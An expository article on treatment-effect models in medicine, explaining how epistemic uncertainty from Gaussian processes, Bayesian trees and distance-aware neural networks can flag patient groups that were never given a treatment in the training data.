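# Epistemic uncertainty as an out-of-distribution signal for patient groups never given a treatment in the training data

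## Patients, treatments and two kinds of uncertainty

A treatment-effect model is a statistical or machine-learning model that uses past patients' records to estimate how a new patient would fare with and without a treatment. A hospital might withhold a certain drug from everyone over 80. Its records would then hold thousands of patients in their sixties and seventies, some treated and some not, and a few hundred patients over 80, all untreated. If a doctor asks a model trained on those records whether an 85-year-old should have the drug, the model will still return a number. That number is based on younger patients and the model's assumptions about age, but the doctor can't tell this from the number alone. *Identifying Causal-Effect Inference Failure with Uncertainty-Aware Models* (Jesson, Shalit and colleagues, 2020) proposes also computing how uncertain the estimate is for lack of data,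 and treating high uncertainty as a warning that the data don't support the estimate. Whether this uncertainty is high for patients like the 85-year-old is partly a mathematical question and partly an experimental one.

Alteplase, a drug that dissolves the clot in an ischaemic stroke, is a close example. It was first licensed only for patients up to age 80 because the trials had excluded older patients, according to the review *Management of Acute Stroke in the Older Person*. Most European regulators did not approve it for patients over 80 until 2018 (Matusevicius, Paiva Nunes and colleagues, 2025, *Safe Implementation of Treatments in Stroke*). Some doctors gave it to them off label in the meantime, so in Europe the over-80s were rarely treated rather than never treated. When a large trial enrolled them (53 percent of its 3,035 patients), they gained more from the drug than younger patients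 did. A model trained only on the early trials could have predicted either benefit or harm for the over-80s, with almost no data to contradict it.

### Two outcomes per patient, one of them missing

Researchers who estimate treatment effects usually start from potential outcomes. Each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it, but only one of them happens. For this reason, *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* (Rosenbaum and Rubin, 1983) describes estimating treatment effects as, in a sense, a missing-data problem.

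The effect on a single patient is therefore out of reach, and models aim at an average over similar patients, the conditional average treatment effect (CATE). Write x for a patient's recorded characteristics (age, blood pressure, diagnoses and so on), μ₁(x) for the expected outcome of such patients with the treatment, and μ₀(x) for their expected outcome without it. Then

CATE(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | x] = μ₁(x) − μ₀(x).

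Suppose the outcome is death within 90 days, coded 1 for death and 0 for survival. A CATE of −0.05 then means five fewer deaths per hundred patients of that kind.

*From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues, 2025) describes two simple ways to estimate the CATE. The first is to fit a single model that takes the treatment as an input, predict a patient's outcome with and without the treatment, and subtract. The second is to fit one model to treated patients and another to untreated patients, then subtract their predictions for the same patient. At the hospital with the age rule, separate models would make the imbalance obvious, because the untreated-outcome model would be trained on hundreds of people over 80 and the treated-outcome model on none.

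Recorded outcomes can stand in for potential outcomes only under certain assumptions. *How do causal assumptions work?* (Labrecque, 2026) explains them one at a time, starting with consistency, which requires that a treated patient's recorded outcome be the Y(1) that the question is about. Consistency fails if, for example, the treated patients in the records received half the intended dose. Another assumption, no hidden confounding, requires that the recorded characteristics include everything that influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If doctors tended to give the drug to patients who looked sturdy, and nobody recorded sturdiness, treated patients would die less often even if the drug did nothing. Gutman and colleagues point out that no test on the data can confirm the absence of hidden confounding, and that the bias it causes need not shrink as the number of patients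 grows. The uncertainty measures described below rely on this assumption, so a low value is not evidence against hidden confounding.

The assumption that fails for the 85-year-old is overlap, also known as positivity. It concerns the propensity score, the quantity that Rosenbaum and Rubin defined as the probability that a patient with given characteristics receives the treatment:

e(x) = P(T = 1 | x), where T = 1 stands for treatment.

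Overlap requires e(x) to lie strictly between 0 and 1 for every kind of patient. Jesson and colleagues state a stricter version, in which e(x) must stay between η and 1 − η for some fixed η > 0, so every kind of patient has at least probability η of receiving each option. At the hospital, e(x) might be near one half for many 70-year-olds, but it is 0 for anyone over 80, which violates overlap.

A standard analysis can miss such a failure. In Labrecque's example, some tertiary hospitals (large referral centres) adopt a prenatal programme and no other hospitals do. Newborns at tertiary hospitals die at the same rate with or without the programme, so a regression that adjusts for hospital type estimates an effect of zero. An unwary analyst would conclude that the programme has no effect at any hospital, although the estimate comes entirely from the tertiary hospitals.

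Gaps like this can arise from treatment rules or by chance. Gutman and colleagues warn that clear clinical guidelines tend to create them, because patients of a certain kind then nearly always get the same treatment and leave no data on the alternative. A gap can also occur by chance because the sample is small or the subgroup is rare, which *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) treats separately as a stochastic violation. More records from the same hospital will eventually fill a chance gap, but never one created by a rule. A never-treated group is a patient group in which no one received the treatment in the training data, whether by rule or by chance.

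Machine-learning researchers call a case in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. A never-treated group is OOD for predictions of the treated outcome, because no treated patient in the training data belongs to it, but it may be in-distribution for predictions of the untreated outcome. A child who arrives at a hospital for adults is OOD for both predictions. Experiments on patients like the child are more common than experiments on patients like the 85-year-old, and a method that succeeds on one kind of patient may fail on the other.

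### Chance and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in outcomes that would remain even with data on more patients of the same kind. If about 30 percent of untreated 70-year-olds with a certain record die within 90 days, a million more such records would make that estimate more precise but would not make it easier to predict whether the next patient will die. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and additional relevant data could reduce it. The hospital's uncertainty about the drug in people over 80 is epistemic because a trial in that age group would reduce it.

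The word "relevant" is necessary in that definition. Many authors leave it out and define epistemic uncertainty as whatever more training data would remove, but Young (2026) proved in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that this is not correct in general. The proof uses a small artificial problem with two kinds of case, A and B. One hidden coin flip sets the outcome of every B case, while each A outcome is a separate fair coin toss, unrelated to the hidden flip. The training data contain only A cases, so adding more of them does not reduce the uncertainty about a B case at all, but observing a single B case removes it. Young also shows that when a small share of the data comes from B and the B outcomes are somewhat noisy, a data set of n cases does essentially nothing to reduce this uncertainty unless that share is at least about 1/n.

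In medicine, we can presumably learn something about the drug's effect at 85 from its effect at 75. But we have to assume how much, and we can't check that assumption against the hospital's records.

The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on what the hospital records. If it adds a frailty score, some of what looked like chance may become predictable. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, therefore call the usual split a modelling convention and not a property of the data. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) go further in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, arguing that researchers have used the two words for so many distinct quantities that the discussion has become incoherent. The rough distinction seems good enough for a warning about missing data, as long as one states which formula is in use.

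### Measuring disagreement between plausible models

Both of the usual formulas measure how much the predictions of several plausible models differ. Models that fit the data equally well should make similar predictions where data are plentiful, but their predictions can differ where data are missing.

An outcome function here is any rule that assigns a risk to each kind of patient. Bayesian methods get the collection of plausible models by giving probabilities to possible outcome functions, called the prior before the training data come in and the posterior afterwards. An ensemble usually takes less computation. It consists of several models trained separately on the same task, typically neural networks with different random starting points. Let M plausible models give the patient predicted death risks p₁, …, p_M, with average p̄.

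One measure is the variance of the predictions, the average of (pₘ − p̄)² over the models. For a yes-or-no outcome it fits into an exact accounting, which appears in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026):

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pₘ(1 − pₘ) + variance of pₘ.

The left side is the total variance of the outcome, the first term on the right is the aleatoric part, and the last term is the epistemic part.

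The other measure is mutual information, which uses entropy in place of variance. The entropy of a predicted risk p is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It equals 1 bit when p is 0.5 and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. Mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions:

MI = H(p̄) − average of H(pₘ).

It is the amount that one would expect to learn, in bits, about which model is right by observing this patient's outcome.

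Suppose two models both give a patient a risk of 0.5. The average risk is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each model's own entropy is also 1 bit, and subtracting it leaves a mutual information of 0, because the models agree on even odds. Now suppose one model gives 0.05 and the other 0.95. The average risk and its entropy are unchanged, but each model's prediction is nearly certain, with an entropy of about 0.29 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.71 bits. A doctor who saw only the average risk would see 50 percent in both cases.

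| Predictions of the two models | Entropy of the average (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Variance of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 and 0.95 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.2025 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

Gillis and Trappenberg note that mutual information can stay low when models disagree but each model's prediction is itself uncertain. As the last row illustrates, predicted risks of 30 and 70 percent then produce a small score. The variance drops by nearly as much in this example, so switching measures would not restore the warning.

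Treatment decisions depend on the CATE, and Jesson and colleagues measure uncertainty about it by the variance of μ₁(x) − μ₀(x) across plausible models. Suppose two models both give the 85-year-old an untreated risk of 0.30, since the hospital has plenty of untreated patients over 80, but give treated risks of 0.05 and 0.95. The CATE is then −0.25 under the first model, where the drug lowers the risk, and +0.65 under the second, where the drug raises it. The variance of the CATE is 0.2025, all of it from the treated risk. When both risks vary across models, their errors can move together and partly cancel in the subtraction. They cannot cancel much when one risk hardly varies, as is usually the case for a never-treated group whose untreated outcomes are well documented.

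How informative the two measures are depends on the collection of models. According to *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026), both measures equal the expected regret when the model is fully Bayesian. Regret is the model's extra error compared with the best possible predictor, using logarithmic loss for mutual information and squared error for variance. However, the expectation is taken over the model's own posterior, and Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that with finite data, mutual information is only an estimate, possibly a very poor one, of the uncertainty that further data would remove. In the example, if both models had given the treated 85-year-old a risk of 0.05, both measures would have been zero, even with no more data on treated 85-year-olds.

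### Scoring the warning

Researchers commonly test an uncertainty score by checking whether it tends to be higher for OOD patients than for familiar, in-distribution ones. The usual summary is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a random OOD patient gets a higher score than a random familiar patient, with ties counting half. If three OOD patients score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 and two familiar ones score 0.3 and 0.1, the OOD patient scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. As Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) explained in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, an uninformative score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the score tends to be higher for familiar patients. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and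 is closely related to rank-based significance tests. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction on Medical Tabular Data*, Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti (2020) applied this procedure to intensive-care records by withholding certain patient groups from training and including them at test time. Their test concerns unfamiliar patients in general, because they removed these groups from the training data entirely, not just from its treated patients.

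A high AUROC shows that a score separates two sets of patients, but not that it tracks how wrong the predictions are. Paplhám and colleagues show that the best possible score for OOD detection is a ratio of two densities, how common a case is among OOD inputs divided by how common it is among familiar ones. This ratio does not include outcomes. They also compared fourteen uncertainty methods on images that many people had labelled, which let them estimate the regret directly. On one standard set of photographs, the ranking of the methods by OOD detection barely correlated with their ranking by regret (0.18 and 0.04, depending on how unusual the OOD images were). On a set of face photographs with age estimates, the correlations were moderate, at 0.64 and 0.47. These experiments tested unfamiliar images and did not involve treatments.

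## What the data cannot say about a group that was never treated

At the hospital with the age rule, the training data include 85-year-olds, but none who were given the drug. Jesson and colleagues treat this as a covariate shift, which means that a model's inputs in use follow a different distribution from its training inputs. On this view, tools for detecting unfamiliar inputs should also work for never-treated groups. The argument seems right about the data, but whether epistemic uncertainty rises for these groups also depends on the model.

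### Missing overlap as covariate shift

How familiar a kind of patient is to the treated-outcome model depends on their share of the treated patients, which Bayes' rule gives:

p(x | T = 1) = e(x) · p(x) / P(T = 1).

Here p(x) is the share of patients in the records who have characteristics x. When the propensity score e(x) is near 0, these patients' share of the treated group is also near 0. Suppose the hospital has records for 3,600 patients aged 60 to 80, half of them treated, and 400 patients over 80, all untreated. People over 80 then make up 10 percent of all patients, 18 percent of the untreated and none of the treated. If doctors had treated 1 percent of the patients over 80, that group would account for 4 of the 1,804 treated patients.

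Because the formula also contains p(x), a low propensity score does not always mean there is too little data. A hospital that treated 1 percent of 40,000 patients over 80 would have 400 treated cases to learn from. Jesson and colleagues use this difference between a low propensity score and a lack of data in one of their experiments.

In a never-treated group, the shift affects only the treated-outcome model. In a group that always gets the treatment, such as patients with a severe infection for which everyone gets antibiotics, e(x) is near 1 and the shift affects only the untreated-outcome model. If a group is absent from the records, like the child at the adult hospital, p(x) is near 0 and the inputs are unlike the training data for both models.

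When a group is in the training records but has only ever received one option, a developer can list the unfamiliar inputs in advance by switching the treatment in those records. Jesson and colleagues do this for one of their models. For each switched record, training pulls the model's internal description of the patient towards its prior, which keeps the prediction uncertain. A developer can't make such a list for groups absent from the records without knowing which patients will appear later.

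### Which part of the variance grows

Jesson and colleagues use the law of total variance to split the uncertainty about a patient's treatment effect into its aleatoric and epistemic parts:

Var(Y(1) − Y(0) | x) = E[Var(Y(1) − Y(0) | x, model)] + Var(μ₁(x) − μ₀(x)).

The first term on the right is aleatoric. It is the patient-to-patient variation in the effect within each plausible model, averaged over the models. The last term is their epistemic measure, the variance of the CATE across plausible models. The aleatoric term would be hard to trust in any case, because it depends on how Y(1) and Y(0) vary together in the same patient, and the data provide no information about that association, as Li, Ding and Mealli (2022) point out in *Bayesian Causal Inference*.

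The epistemic term expands to

Var(μ₁) + Var(μ₀) − 2 Cov(μ₁, μ₀).

The table below shows this calculation for predicted death risks. It assumes that the standard deviation of a prediction across plausible models is 0.02 where data are plentiful and 0.30 where there are none, and that the errors in the two predictions are unrelated.

| Group | Var(μ₁) | Var(μ₀) | Variance of the CATE | Standard deviation |
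|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some treated, some not | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.0008 | 0.03 |
| Never treated | 0.09 | 0.0004 | 0.0904 | 0.30 |
| Always treated | 0.0004 | 0.09 | 0.0904 | 0.30 |
| Absent from the records | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

With these numbers, the absent group has about twice the variance of the never-treated group. A method that flags absent patients well could therefore do worse on never-treated patients, who have only one uncertain prediction instead of two.

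The variance of the CATE also depends on the covariance between the two predictions. Suppose all plausible models agree that the drug lowers the risk by 0.05 and disagree only about the child's risk without it. Both predictions then vary a great deal, but they vary together, so the variance of the CATE is 0. Jesson and colleagues write that the variance of the CATE is large when there is no overlap because at least one of the two outcome variances is large. That holds for models that can disagree about the drug's effect where data are missing, but Bayes' rule establishes only that the data are missing.

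### Gaps from rules and gaps from chance

How to handle a gap in the data depends on whether a rule or chance created it. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, call a gap created by a rule structural. More data of the same kind would not fill a structural gap, so it is a problem of identifiability. A gap created by chance is a problem of estimability in the sample at hand.

Their medical example of a structural gap is penicillin for people with a penicillin allergy. They count the gap as structural even though the propensity score isn't exactly 0, because doctors occasionally give these patients penicillin by mistake. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, gives the example of thrombolysis (treatment with a drug such as alteplase), which current guidelines rule out for patients who arrive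 more than 24 hours after their stroke.

The records alone may not be enough to tell whether a gap is structural. Zivich and colleagues illustrate this with an invented sample of 246 people, in which all 15 people of one kind took the treatment. The sample could come from a population where such people always take it, or from one where 1 percent of them don't. Even in the second population, 15 such people would probably all be treated, though Zivich and colleagues call that sample "unlucky". The probability of seeing no untreated person among them is 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86. A sample would need about 300 such people to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one who was untreated.

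The same calculation for the hospital suggests a rule. If doctors gave the drug to 1 percent of people over 80, the chance of finding none treated among 400 would be about 2 percent. But if they gave it to 0.1 percent, the chance would be 67 percent, so someone still has to ask the doctors whether there was a rule.

Wolf, Shabat and Shteingart (2021) automate this kind of check in *Positivity Validation Detection and Explainability via Zero Fraction Multi-Hypothesis Testing*. They sort cases into 100 bins by estimated propensity score, look for bins that contain only treated or only untreated cases, and test whether chance could explain each one, correcting for the number of tests. A decision tree then describes the gap in readable rules. They tried the method on a software company's marketing emails, not on patients, and it identified a segment they had deliberately removed.

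Collecting more records can close a chance gap, but Zivich and colleagues note that it does not if x includes even one continuous variable, such as exact body mass index. Analysts then need a model to fill the gaps, and the model's settings can matter a lot. In the invented sample, a random forest (a collection of decision trees) gave treatment probabilities close to those of a simple regression when each final branch had to hold at least ten people. With a minimum of five, it could estimate a probability of exactly zero for the group with the gap, and the usual weighting formula would then divide by zero.

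For structural gaps, Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, derive a range for the average treatment effect without extrapolating. They assume no hidden confounding and an outcome between 0 and 1, estimate what they can where overlap holds, and set the missing average outcomes to their lowest and highest possible values. Suppose the drug lowers the death risk by 0.05 among the hospital's patients aged 80 or under, and untreated patients over 80 have a risk of 0.30. The treated risk over 80 could be anything from 0 to 1, so the effect in that group lies between −0.30 and +0.70. Averaged over all 4,000 patients, the effect lies between −0.075 and +0.025. The width of this range, 0.10, equals the share of patients without overlap. Such bounds can be informative about a whole population when the gap is small, but for the never-treated group they always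 have width 1.

*Estimating Individual Treatment Effects using Non-Parametric Regression Models* (Caron, Baio and Manolopoulou, 2020) goes further, claiming that where the propensity score is 0, the expected treated outcome does not exist and estimating it makes no sense. This seems too strong. The hospital has no treated patients over 80 whose outcomes it could average, but people over 80 would still respond to the drug in some way, and a trial could measure that response, as one did for alteplase. *Hierarchical Bias-Driven Stratification for Interpretable Causal Effect Estimation* (Ter-Minassian, Szlak and colleagues, 2024) takes a more practical approach, using a decision tree that describes the groups without overlap by their recorded characteristics and makes no estimate for them.

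### A coefficient that keeps its prior

A small regression shows how a model can nonetheless report high confidence about a never-treated group. Let the outcome be a recovery score, measured in standard deviations. Write t = 1 for treated patients and g = 1 for members of the group, with 0 otherwise:

expected outcome = a + b·g + c·t + d·t·g.

Outside the group, untreated patients average a and treated patients average a + c. Untreated members of the group average a + b. These three averages determine a, b and c. Treated members of the group would average a + b + c + d, but the data include none. The product t·g, which d multiplies, is 0 in every record, so every value of d fits the data equally well. If d is independent of the other coefficients in the prior, its posterior is the same as its prior.

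*Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (Gustafson, 2020) gives the general rule that if the distribution of the data does not depend on a quantity once the other parameters are fixed, no data set can revise the prior on that quantity given those parameters. One of its examples is a survey of 787 people for HIV, in which 36 test results were missing. If the prior on the share of infected people among those without a result is uniform, the posterior is also uniform, whatever the other 751 results are.

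In the regression, the effect of treatment in the group is c + d. Suppose the data leave a posterior variance of 0.01 for c. Omitting the t·g term is equivalent to giving d a prior variance of 0, so the effect in the group has a standard deviation of √0.01 = 0.1. With the same data and a prior variance of 1 for d, the standard deviation is √1.01, or about 1.005.

| Prior standard deviation of d | Standard deviation of the group's effect | The same, with unlimited records of the same kind |
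|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.005 | 1 |

The last column is more worrying. If the model has no t·g term, more records of younger patients shrink its uncertainty about the over-80s to zero, even though nobody over 80 has had the drug. If the model includes the term, the uncertainty levels off at a level set by the prior for d.

The hospital can't find out from its own records which model is better. Both make the same predictions for every combination in those records, so a test on held-out patients would give them the same score. Gustafson shows that Bayesian model comparison may not help. When two models share the same prior for everything the data can inform, more data never changes the odds between them. A modeller who gave even odds to prior variances of 0 and 1 would report a standard deviation of about 0.71, no matter how much data came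 in.

Model comparison can mislead. In the HIV survey, it favoured by a factor of 3.73 the assumption that infection was equally common among people with and without a test result, although that assumption cannot be checked against the data. The factor came from the two models' priors on quantities that the data did inform.

So the prior for d has to come from outside the records. *Stress-Testing Assumptions* (Oganisian, 2026) recommends giving untestable quantities explicit priors and using them to examine how violated assumptions would change the conclusions. Its examples are misrecorded treatments, hidden confounding and missing outcomes, but the advice also applies to d. An analyst can show clinicians several rows of the table and ask which they find reasonable. The clinicians should question the centre of the prior as well as its width. A prior for d centred on 0 assumes that the group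 responds like everyone else on average, which would be clearly wrong for penicillin in people allergic to it.

### One outcome model or two

Modellers who use machine learning rarely write down anything like d. They fit either a single outcome model or a separate model for each treatment option, and this choice indirectly sets the prior for d. *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* (Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues, 2017) calls the first approach an S-learner and the second a T-learner. According to Li and colleagues, the two are equivalent in linear regression if the single model lets the treatment interact with the patient characteristics. With nonlinear models, they often give markedly different answers.

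With separate models, the regression for treated patients has its own coefficient for the group, which corresponds to b + d. No treated patient belongs to the group, so this coefficient keeps its prior, and the uncertainty is wide if the prior is. But the treated model ignores the outcomes of untreated patients in the group. Suppose that members of the group recover much less well than others (b = −2) and that the drug has no effect on anyone. If the prior for the treated model's group coefficient has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the model predicts that treated members will do as well as other treated patients. Subtracting the untreated model's prediction then gives an estimated benefit of 2 instead of 0, with a reported standard deviation of about 1.

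Hahn, Murray and Carvalho (2017), in *Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference*, object to separate models for a related reason. If the two outcomes have independent priors with equal variance, the prior on their difference, the treatment effect, has twice that variance. They call this "plainly nonsensical" when an analyst has good reason to expect a small effect. Their Bayesian causal forest instead has one component for the untreated outcome and another for the effect, with a prior that favours effects that vary little between patients.

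They compared the causal forest with Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), a method that adds up many small decision trees, on simulated data. With 250 patients, a nonlinear outcome and a constant effect, the root-mean-square CATE error was 2.42 for separate BART models, 1.20 for a single BART model and 0.63 for the causal forest. The separate models also had the widest intervals, but these contained the true effect only 80 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the single model and 94 percent for the causal forest. Every simulated patient had a treatment probability between 5 and 95 percent, so these results are for data with overlap. In a never-treated group, a preference for uniform effects acts like a narrow prior for d, so it would weaken the warning.

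A single tree-based model's assumptions about d are harder to state. Caron and colleagues note that BART picks the variables for its splits at random, so some trees may never split on treatment, especially when there are many patient characteristics. In an example from Künzel and colleagues, however, 97.5 percent of the trees in a random forest split on treatment first, after which the model worked like two separate ones. Hahn and colleagues add that a single BART model's implied prior for the effect depends on incidental features of the data, such as the number of patient characteristics.

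Fitting separate models to treated and untreated patients doesn't guarantee a warning either. Li and colleagues describe a simulation with 250 patients in each group and one patient characteristic. The characteristic averaged 35 among the treated and 60 among the untreated, with a standard deviation of 8 in both groups, so the groups overlapped well only between about 40 and 50. The true effect was 5 for everyone. When they fitted a straight line to each group, the intervals for the CATE were too narrow where overlap was poor. A straight line has only an intercept and a slope, and data from one part of the range can be enough to estimate both precisely, so the plausible lines stay close together even well outside that part.

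BART gave wider intervals than the straight lines, but their width stayed about the same however poor the overlap was. This casts doubt on the earlier proposal in *Assessing lack of common support in causal inference using Bayesian nonparametrics* (Hill and Su, 2013) to use BART's uncertainty to decide which cases to discard for lack of overlap. But the evidence on tree-based models is mixed. In simulations in *Addressing Positivity Violations in Causal Effect Estimation using Gaussian Process Priors* (2021), the uncertainty of Bayesian causal forests did rise as overlap fell, though less than that of a Gaussian process. Intervals from a Gaussian process also widened in the example from Li and colleagues.

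## Models that return to their prior where data run out

The uncertainty of a Gaussian process depends directly on how far a new patient is from the patients in the training data, which is why its intervals widened in Li and colleagues' simulation while those of a straight line stayed narrow. Its estimates follow the recorded outcomes near the data, but far from the data both the estimate and its uncertainty return to the prior, which the modeller chose in advance. If a hospital fits a Gaussian process only to its treated patients, high uncertainty should therefore flag a never-treated group, as long as the group is far enough from those patients and the prior is wide enough.

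### Gaussian processes step by step

Take the treated-outcome function μ₁, with age as the only patient characteristic. A Gaussian process is a prior over such functions, under which the values at any set of ages have a joint normal distribution. The modeller specifies a prior mean, here 0, and a kernel, which is a formula for the covariance between the function's values at two ages. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

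k(x, x′) = v · exp(−d²/2L²),

where d is the difference in age, v is the prior variance and L is the length scale. At two ages much less than L apart, the function has nearly the same value. At ages several times L apart, its values are almost unrelated.

Suppose a hospital has given the drug to a single patient, aged 55, whose recovery score was y, and that scores vary randomly around their expected value with variance σ². Then for a patient of age x,

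posterior mean = k(x, 55) · y / (v + σ²),

posterior variance = v − k(x, 55)² / (v + σ²).

Let v = 1, L = 10 years and σ² = 0.1. For a 60-year-old, five years away, k is exp(−0.125), or 0.88, and the variance is 1 − 0.78/1.1, or about 0.29. For an 85-year-old, thirty years away, k is 0.011 and the variance is about 1.00, equal to the prior variance.

| Age | Kernel value | Posterior mean if y = 1 | Posterior variance |
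|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 60 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 65 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 75 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| 85 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The variance formula does not include the outcome y, so with fixed settings the uncertainty depends on which patients got the drug, not on how they fared. More treated patients of the same age reduce the variance only at nearby ages. With 1,000 treated 55-year-olds, the variance at age 60 would fall from 0.29 to 0.22, but at 85 it would still be 1.00.

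### A Gaussian process for the treatment effect

In *Addressing Positivity Violations in Causal Effect Estimation using Gaussian Process Priors*, Zhu, Mitra and Roy put a prior of this kind on the treatment effect itself. Their model is

outcome = μ(x) + Δ(x) · t + noise,

where t is again 1 for treated patients, μ(x) is the expected outcome without treatment, and Δ(x) is the CATE. The prior for μ is centred on a linear regression and the prior for Δ on zero. Far from any treated patient, the estimated effect therefore goes to zero and its variance goes to the prior's. They work out the case of one treated and one untreated patient, with μ held fixed. The variance of the untreated patient's effect has the same form as the formula above, so the same settings again give 0.29 at five years and 1.00 at thirty.

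They built the method for gaps that arise by chance, and write that discarding or down-weighting patients may work better for gaps created by rules. Their simulations vary the overlap between treated and untreated patients. This is closer to the problem of never-treated groups than a test on entirely unfamiliar patients, but they evaluate estimates of the average effect across all patients, not the effect in the gap.

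In one set of simulations, half of 500 patients received the treatment, and the outcome depended on two characteristics. Zhu and colleagues moved the treated patients further from the untreated ones in three steps and simulated 1,000 data sets at each step. The table gives the average standard deviation that each method reported, followed by the share of its 95 percent intervals that contained the true average effect.

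| Overlap | Gaussian process | Bayesian causal forest | Separate BART models | Single BART model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.024; 100% | 0.012; 36.9% | 0.014; 37.8% | 0.050; 99.0% |
| Middle | 0.030; 99.8% | 0.016; 25.7% | 0.020; 20.4% | 0.054; 90.5% |
| Worst | 0.041; 99.5% | 0.020; 18.9% | 0.026; 12.3% | 0.058; 70.5% |

From the best overlap to the worst, the causal forest's standard deviation rose by about two thirds, nearly the same proportion as the Gaussian process's. Yet the forest's intervals missed the true effect more and more often, which shows that uncertainty can rise in the right place and still be far too small. The tree-based methods tended to give a constant effect in the gap while the true effect kept changing. The Gaussian process's intervals were wider than necessary, which Zhu and colleagues suggest may be because the simulated outcomes contained no random noise.

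The method did much worse with more patient characteristics. With ten relevant characteristics, its 95 percent intervals contained the true effect only 43 percent of the time. This coverage fell to 7 percent with 25 irrelevant characteristics added, and was 35 percent with 50 added. The model uses the same length scale for every characteristic, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that separate length scales might help. Poor coverage with many characteristics seems to us a serious limitation for hospital records, which usually have dozens.

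They also applied the model to 617 critically ill women, 137 of whom had a right heart catheterization, in which doctors thread a tube into the heart to measure pressures. About 45 percent of both groups died within 180 days. After adjusting for many characteristics, the model estimated that catheterization raised the risk of death by about 0.02, with a 95 percent interval from −0.03 to 0.10. Four tree-based methods gave similar estimates but wider intervals than the Gaussian process. No one knows the true effect, so the study can't show whether the narrower interval was justified, though the simulations with many characteristics suggest it may not have been.

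Computation time is another obstacle because it grows with the cube of the number of patients, so twice as many patients take about eight times as long.

### Using Bayesian trees to flag missing comparisons

BART produces many plausible sets of trees, and each set predicts every patient's outcome with and without treatment. *Assessing lack of common support in causal inference using Bayesian nonparametrics* compares the spread of these predictions for the option a patient received with the spread for the other option. Here s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of a patient's predicted outcomes with and without treatment. One rule discards a treated patient when s₀ exceeds the largest s₁ among all treated patients by more than the standard deviation of those s₁ values. Another discards a treated patient when (s₀/s₁)² is above 2.706, or above 3.841 in a stricter version. For untreated patients,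 such as the hospital's over-80s, the rules swap s₀ and s₁.

Hill and Su illustrate this with 120 simulated pupils, some of whom took part in an educational programme. Participants had averaged about 40 on an earlier test and the others about 20, so few non-participants resembled the strongest participants. The true average effect on participants was 12.2 points. BART's intervals for individual pupils widened where overlap ended, but it estimated the average effect at 9.5, with an interval from 7.7 to 11.8 that excluded the true value. The rules then removed 29 participants. The true average effect on the remaining participants was 8.0, and BART estimated 8.2. The standard deviations were useful for flagging pupils here, even though the intervals built from them were too narrow.

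Another of their simulations comes close to the case of a never-treated group. They removed every untreated case in which two characteristics were both above zero, so everyone left in that group had received the treatment. When they made the outcome depend more strongly on the combination of the two characteristics, BART's uncertainty about the missing outcome rose sharply and two of the rules discarded more cases. The stricter ratio rule discarded none with either the weaker or the stronger dependence. Each of these examples uses a single simulated data set, so they don't show how often the rules succeed.

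BART also takes into account whether a characteristic matters for the outcome. In a third simulation, the treated and untreated groups differed on a characteristic that had no influence on the outcome. A standard rule based on propensity scores discarded 62 of the 112 treated cases, while BART's margin rule discarded 7. Hill and Su count this as an advantage, and it is one if the characteristic is irrelevant. But the data can't show whether it is irrelevant in a group that was never treated. If age makes little difference to treated patients under 80, few of BART's trees will split on age, and the model's uncertainty about the drug's effect at 85 may be low.

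Trees also handle distance differently from a Gaussian process. When BART is fitted to treated patients alone, each split on age falls between the ages of two treated patients. If two patients are both older than the oldest treated patient, say 85 and 95, and are otherwise alike, they therefore end up in the same final branches and get the same prediction with the same uncertainty. This fits the nearly constant width of BART's intervals in Li and colleagues' simulation.

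### Neural networks that keep track of distance

A neural network turns a patient's characteristics into an internal description and uses that description to make its prediction. An ordinary network can give a 70-year-old and an 85-year-old almost identical descriptions if separating them did not help in training. A Gaussian process given those descriptions would treat the two patients as similar.

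A spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) is designed to prevent this. In its usual form, each layer adds a correction to its input, and training limits how much the correction can stretch the distance between two patients. If the limit is a factor c below 1, the layer multiplies the distance between the patients by between 1 − c and 1 + c. With c = 0.5 and three layers, the final distance is between 0.125 and about 3.4 times the original, so the network preserves distances only roughly. The output layer is an approximate Gaussian process on the internal descriptions, and its variance grows as a patient's description moves away from those in the training data. The approximation uses a fixed number of features, so computing time does not grow with the cube of the number of training patients, as it would for an exact Gaussian process.

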